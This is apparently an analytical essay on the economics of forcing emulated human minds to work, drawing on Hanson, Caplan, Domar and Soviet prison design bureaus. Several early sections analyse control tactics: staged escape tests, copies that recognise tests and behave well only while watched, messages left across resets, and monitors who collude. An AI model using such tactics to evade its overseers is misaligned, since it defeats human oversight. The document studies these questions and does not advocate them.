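Suppose the owner leaves 3,000 copies, one at a time, with what looks like an unguarded line to the outside world, and none of them uses it. By a standard statistical rule, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than one copy in a thousand would use such a line. But if 10,000 working copies each had one real opportunity, as many as ten might still take it. The rule applies only if the trials are independent. Testing 3,000 copies of the same woman in the same scene is closer to one trial than to 3,000 independent ones, so the owner would have to vary the scene a great deal.

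Copies might also realise that they were being tested. In Hanson's book, emulations in unusual situations suspect that they are in a simulation, and this makes them especially loyal. His emulations have agreed to such tests, but the effect might be similar for copies that haven't. If 99 in every 100 apparent opportunities to escape are staged and a copy can't tell which, it should take one only if escape is worth more than 99 times what it would lose by getting caught. That would strongly deter a copy with a pleasant life ahead, but a copy due for deletion that evening has almost nothing to lose, so even a 1% chance may be worth taking.

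The owner also learns less from a test if the copy suspects it is being tested. A copy that behaves well because it expects a test may behave differently once it is sure an opportunity is real. To make sure, it might look for something it thinks the owner couldn't fake, such as its sister's answer to a question about their childhood. But the owner could coax that answer out of another copy who didn't know why it mattered.

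### Reading and altering the software

Shulman also relies on monitoring the software as it runs. The owner can record the activity of every neuron in the model. But an owner that copied the brain without understanding how it thinks, which Sandberg and Bostrom suppose is possible, couldn't tell from that record what the copy was thinking. Hanson expects owners to remain largely unable to do so. He suggests that one emulation could read the surface of another's mind by putting matching brain areas into matching states. That might reveal anger or a rehearsed lie, but probably not an intention the copy wasn't thinking about.

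Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Hanson's book on his blog Bayesian Investor in 2016, was least sure of its assumptions about how hard human-level minds are to understand. One reason to doubt them is that emulations would make research much easier. As a commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out, an experimenter could make a change, see what happened, reverse it and try again. After enough experiments, the owner might learn to recognise a plan to escape without knowing how brains make plans. But the owner would need examples of such plans to learn from, and the copies best at hiding their plans would not provide any.

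An owner that could find disloyalty in the software might also be able to remove it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expects something cruder, with emulations "lobotomized and drugged" until they think only about their work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this would damage the worker. He argued that breaks make people more productive even when motivation isn't the problem, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that people who pay attention to social relations often do better than people who focus only on the task. His reply has less force against a change that removed only the wish to leave, but nobody knows whether such a change is possible. When a commenter on Econlib proposed keeping the intellect and cutting out self-awareness, Hanson answered that we know of no part of the brain whose removal would do that and leave the rest working.

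### What a reset throws away

An owner who can't read or edit a copy's loyalties can at least keep them from changing, by running each copy only briefly. Hanson expects that copies lasting no longer than a working day will do most emulated work, many of them on tasks that take about an hour of the copy's own time. A settled adult's values are unlikely to change much in an hour.

Resetting a copy to a saved state helps the owner only if that state was acceptable. If the copy already resented the firm when the owner saved it, every reset brings the resentment back. If the state dates from before the copy knew its situation, each reset gives the owner only until the copy finds out and acts, which might not take long given the clues available. A copy that knows a reset is coming also has a reason to act before it happens.

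Resetting a copy doesn't erase what it has written. The firm wants Tuesday's copy to continue Monday's ledger, so Monday's copy can leave a message there. Tuesday's copy is the same person, so it is more likely than anyone else to notice an odd remark. The owner could reduce the notes to bare figures, but then each copy would have to work out again what the last one knew. Hanson's main objection to Shulman's scheme, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, concerns this kind of lost learning, which affects output as well as control.

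A reset also erases any trust the owner has built up. Suppose the firm promises the accountant that after a year of good work she may send her sister a letter, and keeps its word. She then has evidence that the firm is honest. If the firm resets her to the previous January, she loses that evidence, although the firm has already taken the risk of letting the letter out. The firm can tell the reset copy about the letter and show her a recording, but a dishonest firm could make the same recording. Hanson expects emulations in an open economy to want reliable records of their own copying history, but a firm that keeps its copies secret can't bring in an outsider to vouch for its records.

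The owner could save the copy again after the letter and start new copies from there. But that saved state would also contain a year's grievances, friendships and doubts about the arrangement. Trust is a change in loyalty that comes from experience, so resetting the copy to a time before the trust formed would erase it.

### Who supervises at a thousand times human speed

Caplan's argument works only if owners know what their copies can do. In his reply to Hanson on Econlib (2016), he claimed they would know far more than slave owners did, because most copies would descend from a few exceptional people. In a comment under Caplan's five-step argument, McCluskey objected that the claim is plausible only if the work stays much the same over long stretches of the copies' time.

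Hanson's typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed. If a human owner checks on it once a day, it lives through 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, between checks. McCluskey estimated three or four years and compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, a setting in which slavery did not work well. He thought top managers would run much faster and do millennia of work between checks. At a million times human speed, near the top of the range Hanson considers, one day is about 2,700 years. McCluskey expected a company under substantial human control to be too static to compete with one that gave its managers more freedom.

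The owner doesn't have to run its copies that fast. Hardware that runs ten copies at a thousand times human speed could instead run 10,000 at human speed. Either way, the copies get through 240,000 hours of thought a day, and fifty human supervisors working eight hours each could watch one hour in every 600. Slowing the copies down stops any one of them from going years without a check, but jobs whose steps must be done in order take far longer.

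The comparison with sailors also understates what the owner can find out afterwards, since a shipowner could not replay a voyage. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save their state every five minutes of their own time, so an owner who found something wrong could go back through the record and question the copy as it was on the day. This might deter a copy that cared about what happened to it later, but it would do little to stop one that needed only one successful message.

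The owner needs other emulations to provide constant supervision at high speed. Copies of the accountant would understand her work and notice what she was up to, but they would also share her reasons for wanting to leave. McCluskey expected emulated managers to feel for their workers as human managers do. He wondered why an emulated manager who thought that emulations had no experiences that mattered would care about its own future. Hanson expects copies of one person to trust each other more than identical twins do. Supervisors copied from someone else might be less sympathetic, but the owner would have to test their loyalty too and would have the same doubts about the results. The owner could start a new supervisor for each inspection so that none had time to make friends, but a newcomer would understand less of what it saw.

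Shulman proposes a way for groups of emulations that distrust each other to monitor a treaty. Teams drawn from each group watch for breaches, and every member has an independent way to raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public to prevent coded communication, and the monitors are regularly reset to a saved state. The scheme works because each monitor is loyal to a group that wants to know about cheating. An owner could similarly mix supervisors copied from several templates, but if all of them are unfree, they share an interest in not reporting each other.

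Caplan compares human owners to chief executives, who are in charge even though they don't have time to follow the details. In the comments on Caplan's first review, Hanson asked how much control stockholders really have over public companies. Stockholders can rely on auditors, the courts and their managers' desire to keep their jobs. The owner of a hidden workforce can't use the courts, and the workforce's managers can't resign.

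## Whether forced labour would pay

Guards, staged tests and lost learning all cost an owner money, and an owner could avoid most of these costs by hiring copies who want the job. To see when force would be worth the trouble, suppose a free worker's output is worth w an hour, and competition between employers pushes her pay up to w as well. A forced worker produces a fraction d less, or (1 − d)w. It costs s to run, which is the subsistence cost, and m to guard and hide. The owner's hourly profit is then:

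(1 − d)w − s − m

In an invented example, a forced copy costs 10 to run and 20 to guard and hide, and it produces 30% less than a free worker. If free workers earn 100, the copy produces work worth 70 and the owner makes 40. If free workers earn 11, the copy produces work worth 7.7 and the owner loses 22.3. The owner profits only if free workers earn more than about 43.

### Scarce labour and Russian serfs

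Economists had a version of this condition long before anyone applied it to emulations. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 1970), Evsey Domar asked why Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. The Moscow state needed a large army and supported its officers by giving them land. Then conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left for it. Landowners had plenty of land but had to outbid each other for scarce workers, so their estates brought in little. The government helped them by taking away the peasants' right to move. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three.

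He also worked out when an owner would let a slave go. Say a free worker produces Pf and earns Wf, while a slave produces Ps and costs Ws, including any extra supervision. The owner gains by freeing slaves only if:

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

With the figures above and a free wage of 100, a freed copy would produce 30 more an hour but cost 70 more, so the owner profits more by keeping it unfree. At a wage of 11, it would produce 3.3 more and cost 19 less, so the owner profits more by freeing it. The profit formula gives the same condition. Slavery can therefore last even when ending it would make a country richer, because each owner considers only his own profit.

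Domar thought slavery would end most surely in a poor and crowded society. Once free workers earn no more than subsistence, owning people brings no profit, and they "become free provided they stay poor". Free copying would push emulations' wages down in the same way. A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias argued that if a copy earns 0.1% more than it costs to run, a monitoring bill of 0.1% uses up everything the owner could gain by forcing it to work.

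### Minimum wages and hidden copies

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson quotes the economist Paul Krugman making the same point about Russian serfs. People who dislike the idea of an emulation economy tend to fear both slavery and poverty for emulations, and they propose minimum wages or limits on copying to prevent the poverty. Hanson concludes that such rules would make forced copies worth having, because they keep wages far above running costs. He would rather let wages fall to near subsistence than try to find the hidden copies that this gap would encourage.

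His warning applies more to high minimum wages than to low ones. With the figures used here, a legal minimum of 40 would give owners no financial reason to use forced labour, which loses money at any free wage below 43. A minimum of 100 would give them a reason unless guarding and hiding a copy cost more than 60. Inspectors could therefore deter forced labour without finding every hidden machine, as long as they made hiding expensive enough.

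An employer who is willing to break the law could also hide willing copies and underpay them. Suppose that hiding accounts for 5 of the 20 that it costs to guard and hide a forced copy. A volunteer who accepts 11 an hour, produces the full 100 and needs only hiding leaves the employer 84, more than twice the 40 from a forced copy. The employer could pay the volunteer just under 55 and still do better than by using force. High minimum wages would probably produce an illegal market in cheap volunteers before they produced slavery.

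Force would be more profitable for an owner who wanted a particular person and had no willing substitute of similar ability. If volunteers whose work is worth 100 an hour are available for 11, the unwilling accountant's work would have to be worth about 163 an hour if she were free before forcing her became more profitable. An owner who had stolen the file of an outstanding surgeon or engineer might be in that position.

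### Threats that fit the worker

All this assumes that a forced copy does less work than a free one. The table shows what happens without that assumption, with the running cost still at 10.

| Forced copy's output, compared with a free one's | Cost of guarding and hiding | Profit if free workers earn 100 | Profit if free workers earn 11 | Free wage at which the owner breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
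| 30% less | 20 | 40 | −22.3 | 42.9 |
| 10% less | 5 | 75 | −5.1 | 16.7 |
| 20% more | 20 | 90 | −16.8 | 25 |
| 20% more | 1 | 109 | 2.2 | 9.2 |

In the last row, forced copies supply a free copy's output for 9.2 an hour. A free copy costs 10 an hour to run, so it could not compete even if it were paid only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. Competition would then spread slavery instead of ending it. The success of Hanson's remedy and much of his dispute with Caplan depend on whether this row is realistic.

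Caplan thinks the law would not protect emulations and that owners would choose docile people to copy, so guarding them would be cheap. He also argues that threats could make them highly productive. Free workers leave an employer who terrorises them, but Caplan thinks terror motivates workers who can't quit, even in complex tasks. He says past slave owners made limited use of it because they didn't know how much each slave could do. In his example, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his slaves. A low quota avoids this waste but lets the best workers do less than they could. Caplan thinks this is why slave owners often added rewards such as cash and better treatment.

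The trial copies in Caplan's five-step argument would supply that missing information. If they showed that the accountant could finish twelve ledgers in a day, the owner could set that quota for the other copies and threaten any that fell short with what Caplan calls "horrible pain". Since every copy can meet the quota, the owner should seldom have to carry out the threat.

The argument is stronger for short-lived copies than in Caplan's own version. A human who works at her absolute limit on Monday will be slower by Thursday, but an owner who starts fresh copies each morning can ask for Monday's pace every day. Threatening the copies could also take little effort. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested bringing up one emulation in a very harsh environment and then copying it. The owner would need to carry out the punishment only once, and thousands of copies would wake up remembering it and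 expecting more.

Caplan's main evidence is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists, he writes, worked "in the shadow of death" and reached their goal rapidly. Hanson had objected that slaves in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany weren't known for high productivity. Caplan agreed, but replied that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies and only secondarily to produce. He also gave little weight to modern research on motivation, because nearly all of it concerns people who are free to leave. That criticism is fair, but his evidence from the bomb is weaker. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design, so it is hard to know how much of the speed was due to fear.

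### Hanson's four ways of dividing control

Hanson draws on the economic history of slavery to answer this question. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which an owner can keep or hand back in different combinations. Under full control, the owner keeps all of them and uses pain to force particular actions, as with galley rowers, silver miners and cotton pickers. Under mixed control, the slave decides most details of the work, is seldom punished, and keeps some income or status. Mixed control was more common in households, in complex jobs, and where slaves could more easily sabotage the work or escape.

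Under the other two arrangements, the owner gives up most day-to-day control. Under debt, the worker chooses a job and a place to live but must pay off a loan or hand over a share of earnings. Slaves in southern American cities often paid their owners a fixed sum plus a percentage. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or to the worker's friends and family, often with a loan from somebody better placed to collect the debt.

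Hanson expects full control to be efficient for some jobs in an emulation economy, but he expects most jobs to be too complex for it. In those, he thinks, slavery would damage motivation and give owners little that they couldn't get from a loan. His argument doesn't rely on a shortage of slaves. Through most of history, high interest rates made it too expensive to raise slave children, so owners depended on war captives and often worked them to death. Copying removes that limit, and Hanson accepts that a single productive emulation, once enslaved, could fill a whole sector.

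A firm that wants to keep its copies secret has fewer options than a Roman or Virginian owner. It can't sell a copy its freedom, because the copy would leave knowing everything, and it can't let an indebted copy look for work elsewhere. That leaves full control and mixed control, which relies partly on rewards. Those rewards could be cheap. If free workers earn 100 an hour and a copy costs 10 an hour to run, an hour of leisure in a simulated garden costs the owner 10, provided it can start another copy to do the work. So an owner can best afford to treat its workers fairly well where forced labour is most profitable.

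In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) thought Robin Hanson had reviewed the literature too quickly. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population in the American South, but the true figure was at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also called stories about sex between owners and slaves "overrated" because white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that in one set of interviews with former slaves, as many as 10% told African-American interviewers that their father was white. He added that even 1 or 2% could mean a fairly large share of owners had fathered a slave. He also knew of no historian who regarded indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery.

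His last correction concerns credit. Hanson had wondered why southern owners didn't convert slavery into debt. He suggested either that credit markets had failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Historians have found well-developed credit markets that helped planters buy slaves. Banks that lent to planters might still have refused slaves with nothing to pledge, so lack of credit could still be part of the explanation. But a general shortage of credit is a poor explanation, which makes it more plausible that full control was profitable. Together with the population figures, this supports Caplan a little, because it suggests that slavery was a substantial institution where the work suited it.

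### What the boss can't see

Hanson replies to Caplan more directly in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, a story about rowers. A boss who can watch each rower can whip anyone who slacks. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only when the ship arrived, wind and weather affect the result so much that a rower gains little by working hard. The noisier the boss's information, the less any incentive can achieve, however severe the punishment.

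The boss also may not know how hard each man can row. He then has to set a pace that most of them can beat, which lets them row less hard than they could. Economists call this slack an information rent, meaning whatever a worker gains by knowing something about the job that the boss doesn't. A captain who picks a route based on weather and pirates knows much more that the boss doesn't than a rower does, so he gains more. He also has more ways to do harm unnoticed, which gives the owner a reason not to anger him.

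Hanson grants that copying would reduce one kind of information rent, because an owner would learn each template's general abilities. But most rents in complex jobs come from the details of the task. The trial copies showed that the accountant can finish twelve ledgers in a day, but not whether the next one contains a suspicious invoice that deserves three hours of her time. A copy with a quota of twelve has every reason to pass over the invoice, and the owner won't know there was anything to find.

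Copying can also help with this, in a way that Hanson doesn't discuss. The owner can give the same ledger to two copies and compare the results. When free workers earn 100, a second copy adds only 10 in running costs and perhaps a little for guarding, which is worth paying on an important job. When they earn 11, the same expense would make the business unprofitable. The check catches accidents and slacking by one copy. It is less effective against a shortcut that any copy of this woman would take under the same threat, because the two ledgers would agree.

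### Pain for effort, rewards for care

Stefano Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) bases a general model of slavery on a similar distinction, between work that depends mainly on effort and work that depends mainly on care. Pain, with close supervision, gets effort out of people, but ordinary rewards are better at getting care. The model fits the pattern of which slaves owners drove with the whip and which they paid and eventually freed. In the mines of late colonial Potosí, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the gold workings of the Colombian Chocó, where miners had to separate gold from gravel carefully, many slaves gained their freedom.

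Part of the explanation is psychological. Anger and fear raise arousal, and Fenoaltea cites research in which anger improved physical but not mental performance. Another part is the damage a careless or resentful worker can do. On an American plantation, equipment, livestock and other property that needed care were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. Much more was at risk per worker in a Roman vineyard, where vines took years of investment and a bad pruner could spoil them. Even galley rowing was not mindless effort, because the best arrangement of oars required skilled men.

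A copied accountant's work depends almost entirely on care. One wrong figure in a tax return can cost a client more than it costs to run her for a year. On Fenoaltea's model, an owner who frightened her would get more ledgers, but they would be worse. Other work might suit Caplan's method better. If a computer can check a copy's answer to a puzzle in a second, the owner doesn't need to rely on the copy's care, and the main question is whether it can still think while afraid.

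Michael Chwe's *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990) models an employer who can hurt workers as well as pay them. A worker with a decent alternative won't accept a job with a risk of beating unless the pay makes up for it, while a worker with a bad alternative will accept the risk for much less. In the model, employers therefore hurt people who have nowhere better to go, and Chwe uses this result to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers and not adults.

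In Chwe's model the employer takes the worker's alternatives as given. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky thought this missed the main purpose of coercion, which is to make the alternatives worse. In the model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, the employer first spends money on "guns", a word that covers guards, confiscated documents and friendly courts as well as weapons. It then offers a contract of pay for success and punishment for failure. The worker accepts if:

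expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ u − g

Here u is what she could get elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do to her before she gets away. More coercion lowers the right-hand side, so she will accept a worse contract.

They find that coercion raises effort. Suppose an employer pays a bonus of 10 for each success. If the worker works hard and succeeds 90% of the time, the bonus costs him 9 on average. If she makes little effort and succeeds 10% of the time, it costs him 1. With enough coercion, he can drop the bonus and punish failure instead, which saves him 9 in the first case and only 1 in the second. Coercion is therefore most valuable to employers who want hard work, and employers who use it demand more effort. The worker loses more than the employer gains, because he has to spend money on coercion and it only moves wealth from her to him.

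For a hidden copy, u is close to nothing and the owner can raise g by pressing a key. The model therefore implies heavy coercion and high effort, which supports Caplan. But in the model's basic form, the worker chooses only how hard to try, and the employer observes whether the project succeeded. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky let workers invest in skills, coerced workers learn too few of the skills that are useful to their current employer, because being more productive brings more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coercion to be rarer in work that requires such skills or care. For example, an accountant who found a faster method would have good reason to hide it if revealing it would only raise her quota.

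The same model also helps with a difficulty in Domar's hypothesis, which Klein (2018) describes as long debated and largely dismissed. Labour in England became much scarcer after the Black Death, but serfdom didn't come back, and Domar admitted that he had no good economic explanation. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercing them more profitable, but it also improves their opportunities elsewhere, which makes coercion harder. The second effect may have been stronger in western Europe, because serfs could go to the towns. A hidden copy has no such refuge, so higher wages outside would make it more valuable to its owner without improving its chances of leaving. Domar's hypothesis may therefore fit copies better than it fitted English peasants.

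### Stalin's prison engineers

These models cannot show whether an engineer thinks better or worse under guard, or by how much. The closest historical test is the *sharashka*, a Soviet prison where arrested scientists and engineers worked on technical problems for the state. Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, spent about a year in an ordinary Moscow prison after his arrest. According to VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016), the police then moved him and many of his arrested colleagues to a new design bureau at Bolshevo, which had a barracks, a kitchen and a workroom full of desks.

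The bureaus produced aircraft that were used in the war. Vladimir Petlyakov, whom the police had imprisoned in 1937, designed a fast escort fighter there. In 1940, with mass production about to begin, Stalin ordered him to turn it into a dive-bomber within 45 days. It entered service as the Pe-2 in March 1941, and HistoryNet calls it the most successful Soviet twin-engine aeroplane of the war. Tupolev's group designed the Tu-2, a medium bomber that also saw service. Hanson wrote that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour, but these aircraft suggest that his claim is too broad.

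But the prisoners also had rewards to work for. A HistoryNet review of a memoir by the engineer Leonid Kerber describes constant fear of reprisal, but also decent food and clothing and small luxuries such as cigarettes. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, promised Petlyakov and his colleagues their freedom if the dive-bomber succeeded, and Petlyakov got out in 1940. Prisoners at a prison bureau in Kazan also had reason to hope for release if they solved their assigned problem. Tupolev was released in July 1941, before his bomber had received its final name, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*. The prisoners Kerber describes never knew when or whether they would get out, though most eventually did. In Hanson's terms, they worked under mixed control, with ransom at the end.

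The bureaus' work was also easy to check. The policemen and Party officials who watched the designers knew nothing about aviation, but they could find out whether an aeroplane flew, how fast it went and how many bombs it carried. Noise and hidden sabotage are smaller problems when the final product can be tested this way. An owner might get similar results from copied engineers, but perhaps not from copied auditors, whose mistakes may not appear for years.

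Even for the engineers, nobody knows d. We can't compare the bomber Petlyakov designed as a prisoner with what he would have designed in the same months if free, and Tupolev's year in prison was a year of lost design work. Histories of the bureaus dwell on their successes. The Soviet authorities also had a poor idea of the costs. David-Fox (2016), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, describes leaders who for decades either assumed forced labour cost little or nothing, or acted as if its costs were worth bearing. In the same volume, Asif Siddiqi found that this illusion led the secret police to arrest people for their skills, including geologists for the mines. Each arrest took someone away from a job where he was already useful.

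An owner of emulations could measure d better than Stalin could. The owner could let one copy believe it was a free employee with a salary, tell another the truth and threaten it, and then compare their work. If the deceived copy did better, the owner might prefer to deceive all the copies for as long as they believed it.

The ordinary labour camps also provide evidence of what coercion could do alone. They held far more prisoners than the design bureaus and used them for mining and construction, where Fenoaltea's model suggests that pain should work best. Yet Borodkin and Ertz found that the camp administration repeatedly asked its superiors for permission to introduce better ways of motivating prisoners, and sometimes waited years for an answer. Simon Ertz studied one of these systems, in which prisoners who met or exceeded the plan earned days off their sentences. He concluded that profitability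 was a major concern for camp administrators, which counts against Caplan's view that they cared little about output.

Some officials also worried about prisoners who had no hope of leaving. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* quotes a warning that they might organise demonstrations and rebellions "instead of work". Gregory thinks the interior ministry, after long experience of running the camps, understood how powerful credits that shortened sentences were. A firm with secret copies can't safely offer early release as these camp managers did, and a false promise of release would work only if each new copy believed it.

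### What the profit sum leaves out

Owners don't always want profit. *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* draws on a collection of advice that American slave owners wrote for one another in the nineteenth century. The collection led its author, Hanson, to think that most threats of pain were not meant to make slaves work harder. Owners made rules about when to sleep, whom to marry, what to wear and which church to attend, and usually enforced them with beatings. Many also left discipline to overseers, a few of whom could do great harm by beating and raping the people under them. Hanson suspects that the rules were partly a display of dominance. He argues that if such control is inefficient, tougher competition should reduce it. But a secret firm with no rivals would have plenty of profit to spend on its owner's whims.

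Forced labour can also pay through its effect on people who aren't doing it. Miller (2015) argues that the threat of the camps allowed the Soviet state to pay lower wages to everyone outside them, which freed resources for investment and war. A firm that hides its forced copies gains nothing from this, because other workers don't know about the threat. A government that used forced copies openly might gain enough to make forced labour worthwhile even where the formula shows a loss on each copy.

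The cost m covers hiding the copies, but not the consequences of being found out. Under the earlier model of leaks, a business with a thousand insiders has a yearly chance of exposure between 0.4% and 20%. At 20%, a penalty worth more than five years' profit would make the business not worth running for an owner who cared only about money. At 0.4%, the penalty would have to exceed 250 years' profit. A fine could hardly be that large, though a long prison sentence might deter some owners.

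The formula also treats the free wage as fixed, although forced copies would affect it. In Domar's account, slave breeders could keep earning high returns because land was abundant and people reproduce slowly. Copies can be made without that delay, so if several firms have suitable files, their forced copies will push down the price of accounting just as free copies would. With the first set of figures, the price falls until a free accountant's hour sells for about 43, at which point forcing a copy brings in nothing extra.

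## How much extra output copying can give

So far this report has assumed that each copy produces about as much as one worker, or somewhat less if its owner forces it to work. Copying might let an owner get more from the same hardware. The owner can train a mind once before copying it, start each copy fully rested, and give many copies the same problem and keep the best result. An employer of willing copies could do all this too, so these gains favour forced labour only where volunteers refuse the terms.

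### Training one copy for all

Hanson told Gizmodo that an employer could train a single emulation as a lawyer and then have a billion good lawyers. Shulman made a similar point in a guest post reprinted alongside Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008). He thought that teaching every copy a new accounting rule would be very inefficient, and that copies on subsistence pay could not spare thousands of hours for study. He expected investors to pay for one copy's education and recover their money, with interest, from the work of the graduate and its copies.

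The saving depends on how long the knowledge stays useful. Suppose a course takes T hours and each worker then uses it for H hours. If every worker takes the course, an employer pays for T + H hours to get H hours of work. If thousands of copies share one graduate's training, the employer pays for little more than H hours per copy, so each paid hour yields close to 1 + T/H times as much work. For an accountant who studies for 2,000 hours and practises for 10,000, that is only 1.2 times as much. If a change in the tax rules makes the training obsolete after 500 hours of practice, it is 5 times as much. (These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) Shared training therefore saves the most where knowledge goes out of date quickly, or where each copy works only briefly.

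### Starting every task rested

In his 2010 paper, Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it was working best. Whenever a short task comes up, the owner starts a copy from that state, deletes it when the task is done, and runs another fresh copy on the same hardware. People work worse when tired, distracted or bored, and not at all while asleep, so Shulman thinks the procedure might multiply output "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour.

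Suppose a worker spends eight hours a day at an average of 70% of her best pace, which gives 5.6 hours' worth of peak work. An emulation of her that lives normally does the same amount but occupies its hardware for all 24 hours. Fresh copies working in relays, always at peak pace, would produce 24 hours' worth on the same hardware, about 4.3 times as much. Cutting out sleep and leisure gives a factor of 3, and staying at the peak gives another 1.4. So an owner who lets each copy work a full eight-hour day before replacing it still triples output. This roughly matches Hanson's estimate that copies lasting up to a working day save "a factor of two or three" in costs. He expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours a day, and filling the other twelve with work would double their output.

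But a fresh copy knows nothing about the task. If each copy spends half its time reading instructions and the client's file, only 12 of the 24 hours go on work, and the relay's output falls to about 2.1 times that of one ordinary worker. If reading takes up more than 77% of each copy's time, the relay produces less than one ordinary worker who remembers the previous day's work.

Shulman's solution is to save the copy again once it has learned what the job requires. Suppose the reading takes half an hour and each copy then works for half an hour. If k copies start from the same briefed state, work takes up k/(k + 1) of the hardware time. The gain is 2.1 with one copy, 3.9 with ten and 4.2 with a hundred. Saving again recovers the loss when many short tasks need the same briefing, such as checking a hundred invoices against one contract, but recovers nothing when every task has its own file.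 A long briefing also tires the copy that reads it, but the owner could let that copy sleep before saving it, so that one night's sleep serves all the copies that follow. Relays work badly for a novel or a long proof, because each copy has to read what the previous ones wrote.

Working in relays could make forced labour profitable. When free workers earned 11 an hour, a forced copy that did 30% less work produced 7.7 an hour. Its owner spent 10 an hour on running it and 20 on guarding and hiding it, and so lost 22.3. Now suppose free copies insist on sleeping and continuing to live, while forced copies work in relays, which multiplies the output of the owner's hardware by 4.3. If forced copies still do 30% less at any given moment, that hardware produces about 3 times as much as a free copy's (0.7 × 4.3). The output is worth about 33 an hour, which gives the owner a profit of about 3.

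But one suitable volunteer is enough to remove this advantage, because employers can copy that person as often as they like. Hanson thinks emulations will see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, and he told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most emulations will last only a few hours. If he is right, free copies will also work in relays, and competing employers will pass the gain on to customers.

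### Keeping the best of many attempts

Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, suggests that an emulation could also increase its output by copying itself hundreds of times to try different ways of solving a problem or learning a skill. It would then keep the most successful version and copy it many times.

If each attempt has a chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 2%, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 87%. Running copies in parallel saves time but not computing, since a solution takes fifty attempts on average whether the copies work at the same time or one after another.

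An owner who picks the best of many trainees gains more if the winner can be used for later work. Hanson expects employers to want trainees whose productivity varies widely and workers whose productivity varies little, because they can discard the failures and copy the one outstanding graduate. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of ten trainees will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5 and the best of a thousand 3.2, so each tenfold increase in trainees adds less than the last. Shulman thinks owners could also test changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or neurosurgery. He expects most of these to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive.

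The owner also has to recognise the best attempt. That is easy if the copies are looking for a password, but harder if they have written a hundred audits of the same company. Someone has to read the audits, and the most convincing one may not be the most accurate.

### Why a thousand copies may not work a thousand times faster

A thousand copies need a thousand times the hardware of one. At $2 an hour each, they cost $2,000 an hour, and the last one is worth running only if it adds more than $2 an hour to the value of the output. An owner could spend the same money on speed instead. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. One copy at a thousand times human speed would then cost about as much in processing as a thousand copies at human speed, but it would need only one copy's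 worth of memory.

Extra copies finish a single job sooner only if they can divide it. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speed-up from N workers when they can share a fraction p of the job and must do the rest in sequence:

1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a job is divisible, a thousand copies finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one copy. Even a million copies would be less than 10 times as fast, because the indivisible tenth takes as long as before. If 99% is divisible, a thousand copies are 91 times as fast.

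The law limits only how soon a single job can finish. A thousand accountants with a thousand unrelated clients can still do a thousand times the work of one. The owner can also shorten the indivisible part of a job by using all the hardware to run a single fast copy until that part is done. If the cost of running a copy really is proportional to its speed, the whole job then goes a thousand times faster, apart from any waiting on the outside world. If 5% of the original time went on waiting for a client to answer or a chemical to react, extra hardware wouldn't shorten that wait, and the whole job would go only about 20 times faster.

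The copies also need managers. If each manager can look after ten people, a thousand workers need 100 managers, ten managers above them and one at the top. In general, if each manager looks after k people, a firm needs about 1/(k − 1) managers per worker, or 11% here. This proportion stays the same as the firm grows, but information passes through more managers on its way to the top. Hanson expects managers to run faster than their staff and to supervise more of them. A manager who thought a hundred times faster could perhaps look after all thousand workers directly. That would need about as much hardware as a hundred ordinary managers, but one mind would know what everybody was doing. Karnofsky, drawing on Hanson's book, adds that a firm could speed up or slow down whole teams so that every part of a project is ready when the others need it.

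### Research that repeats itself

When many people look for new ideas, some of them find the same one. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and usually model it by making the rate of progress proportional to N^λ, where N is research effort and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. The lower λ is, the more of that effort is duplicated or otherwise wasted.

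Published values of λ differ widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined existing estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes this result as fairly strong diminishing returns, which may mean that researchers cannot easily divide their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75, a value taken from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The table shows how many times faster research would go with more copies than with one.

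| Copies doing research | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 31,600 |

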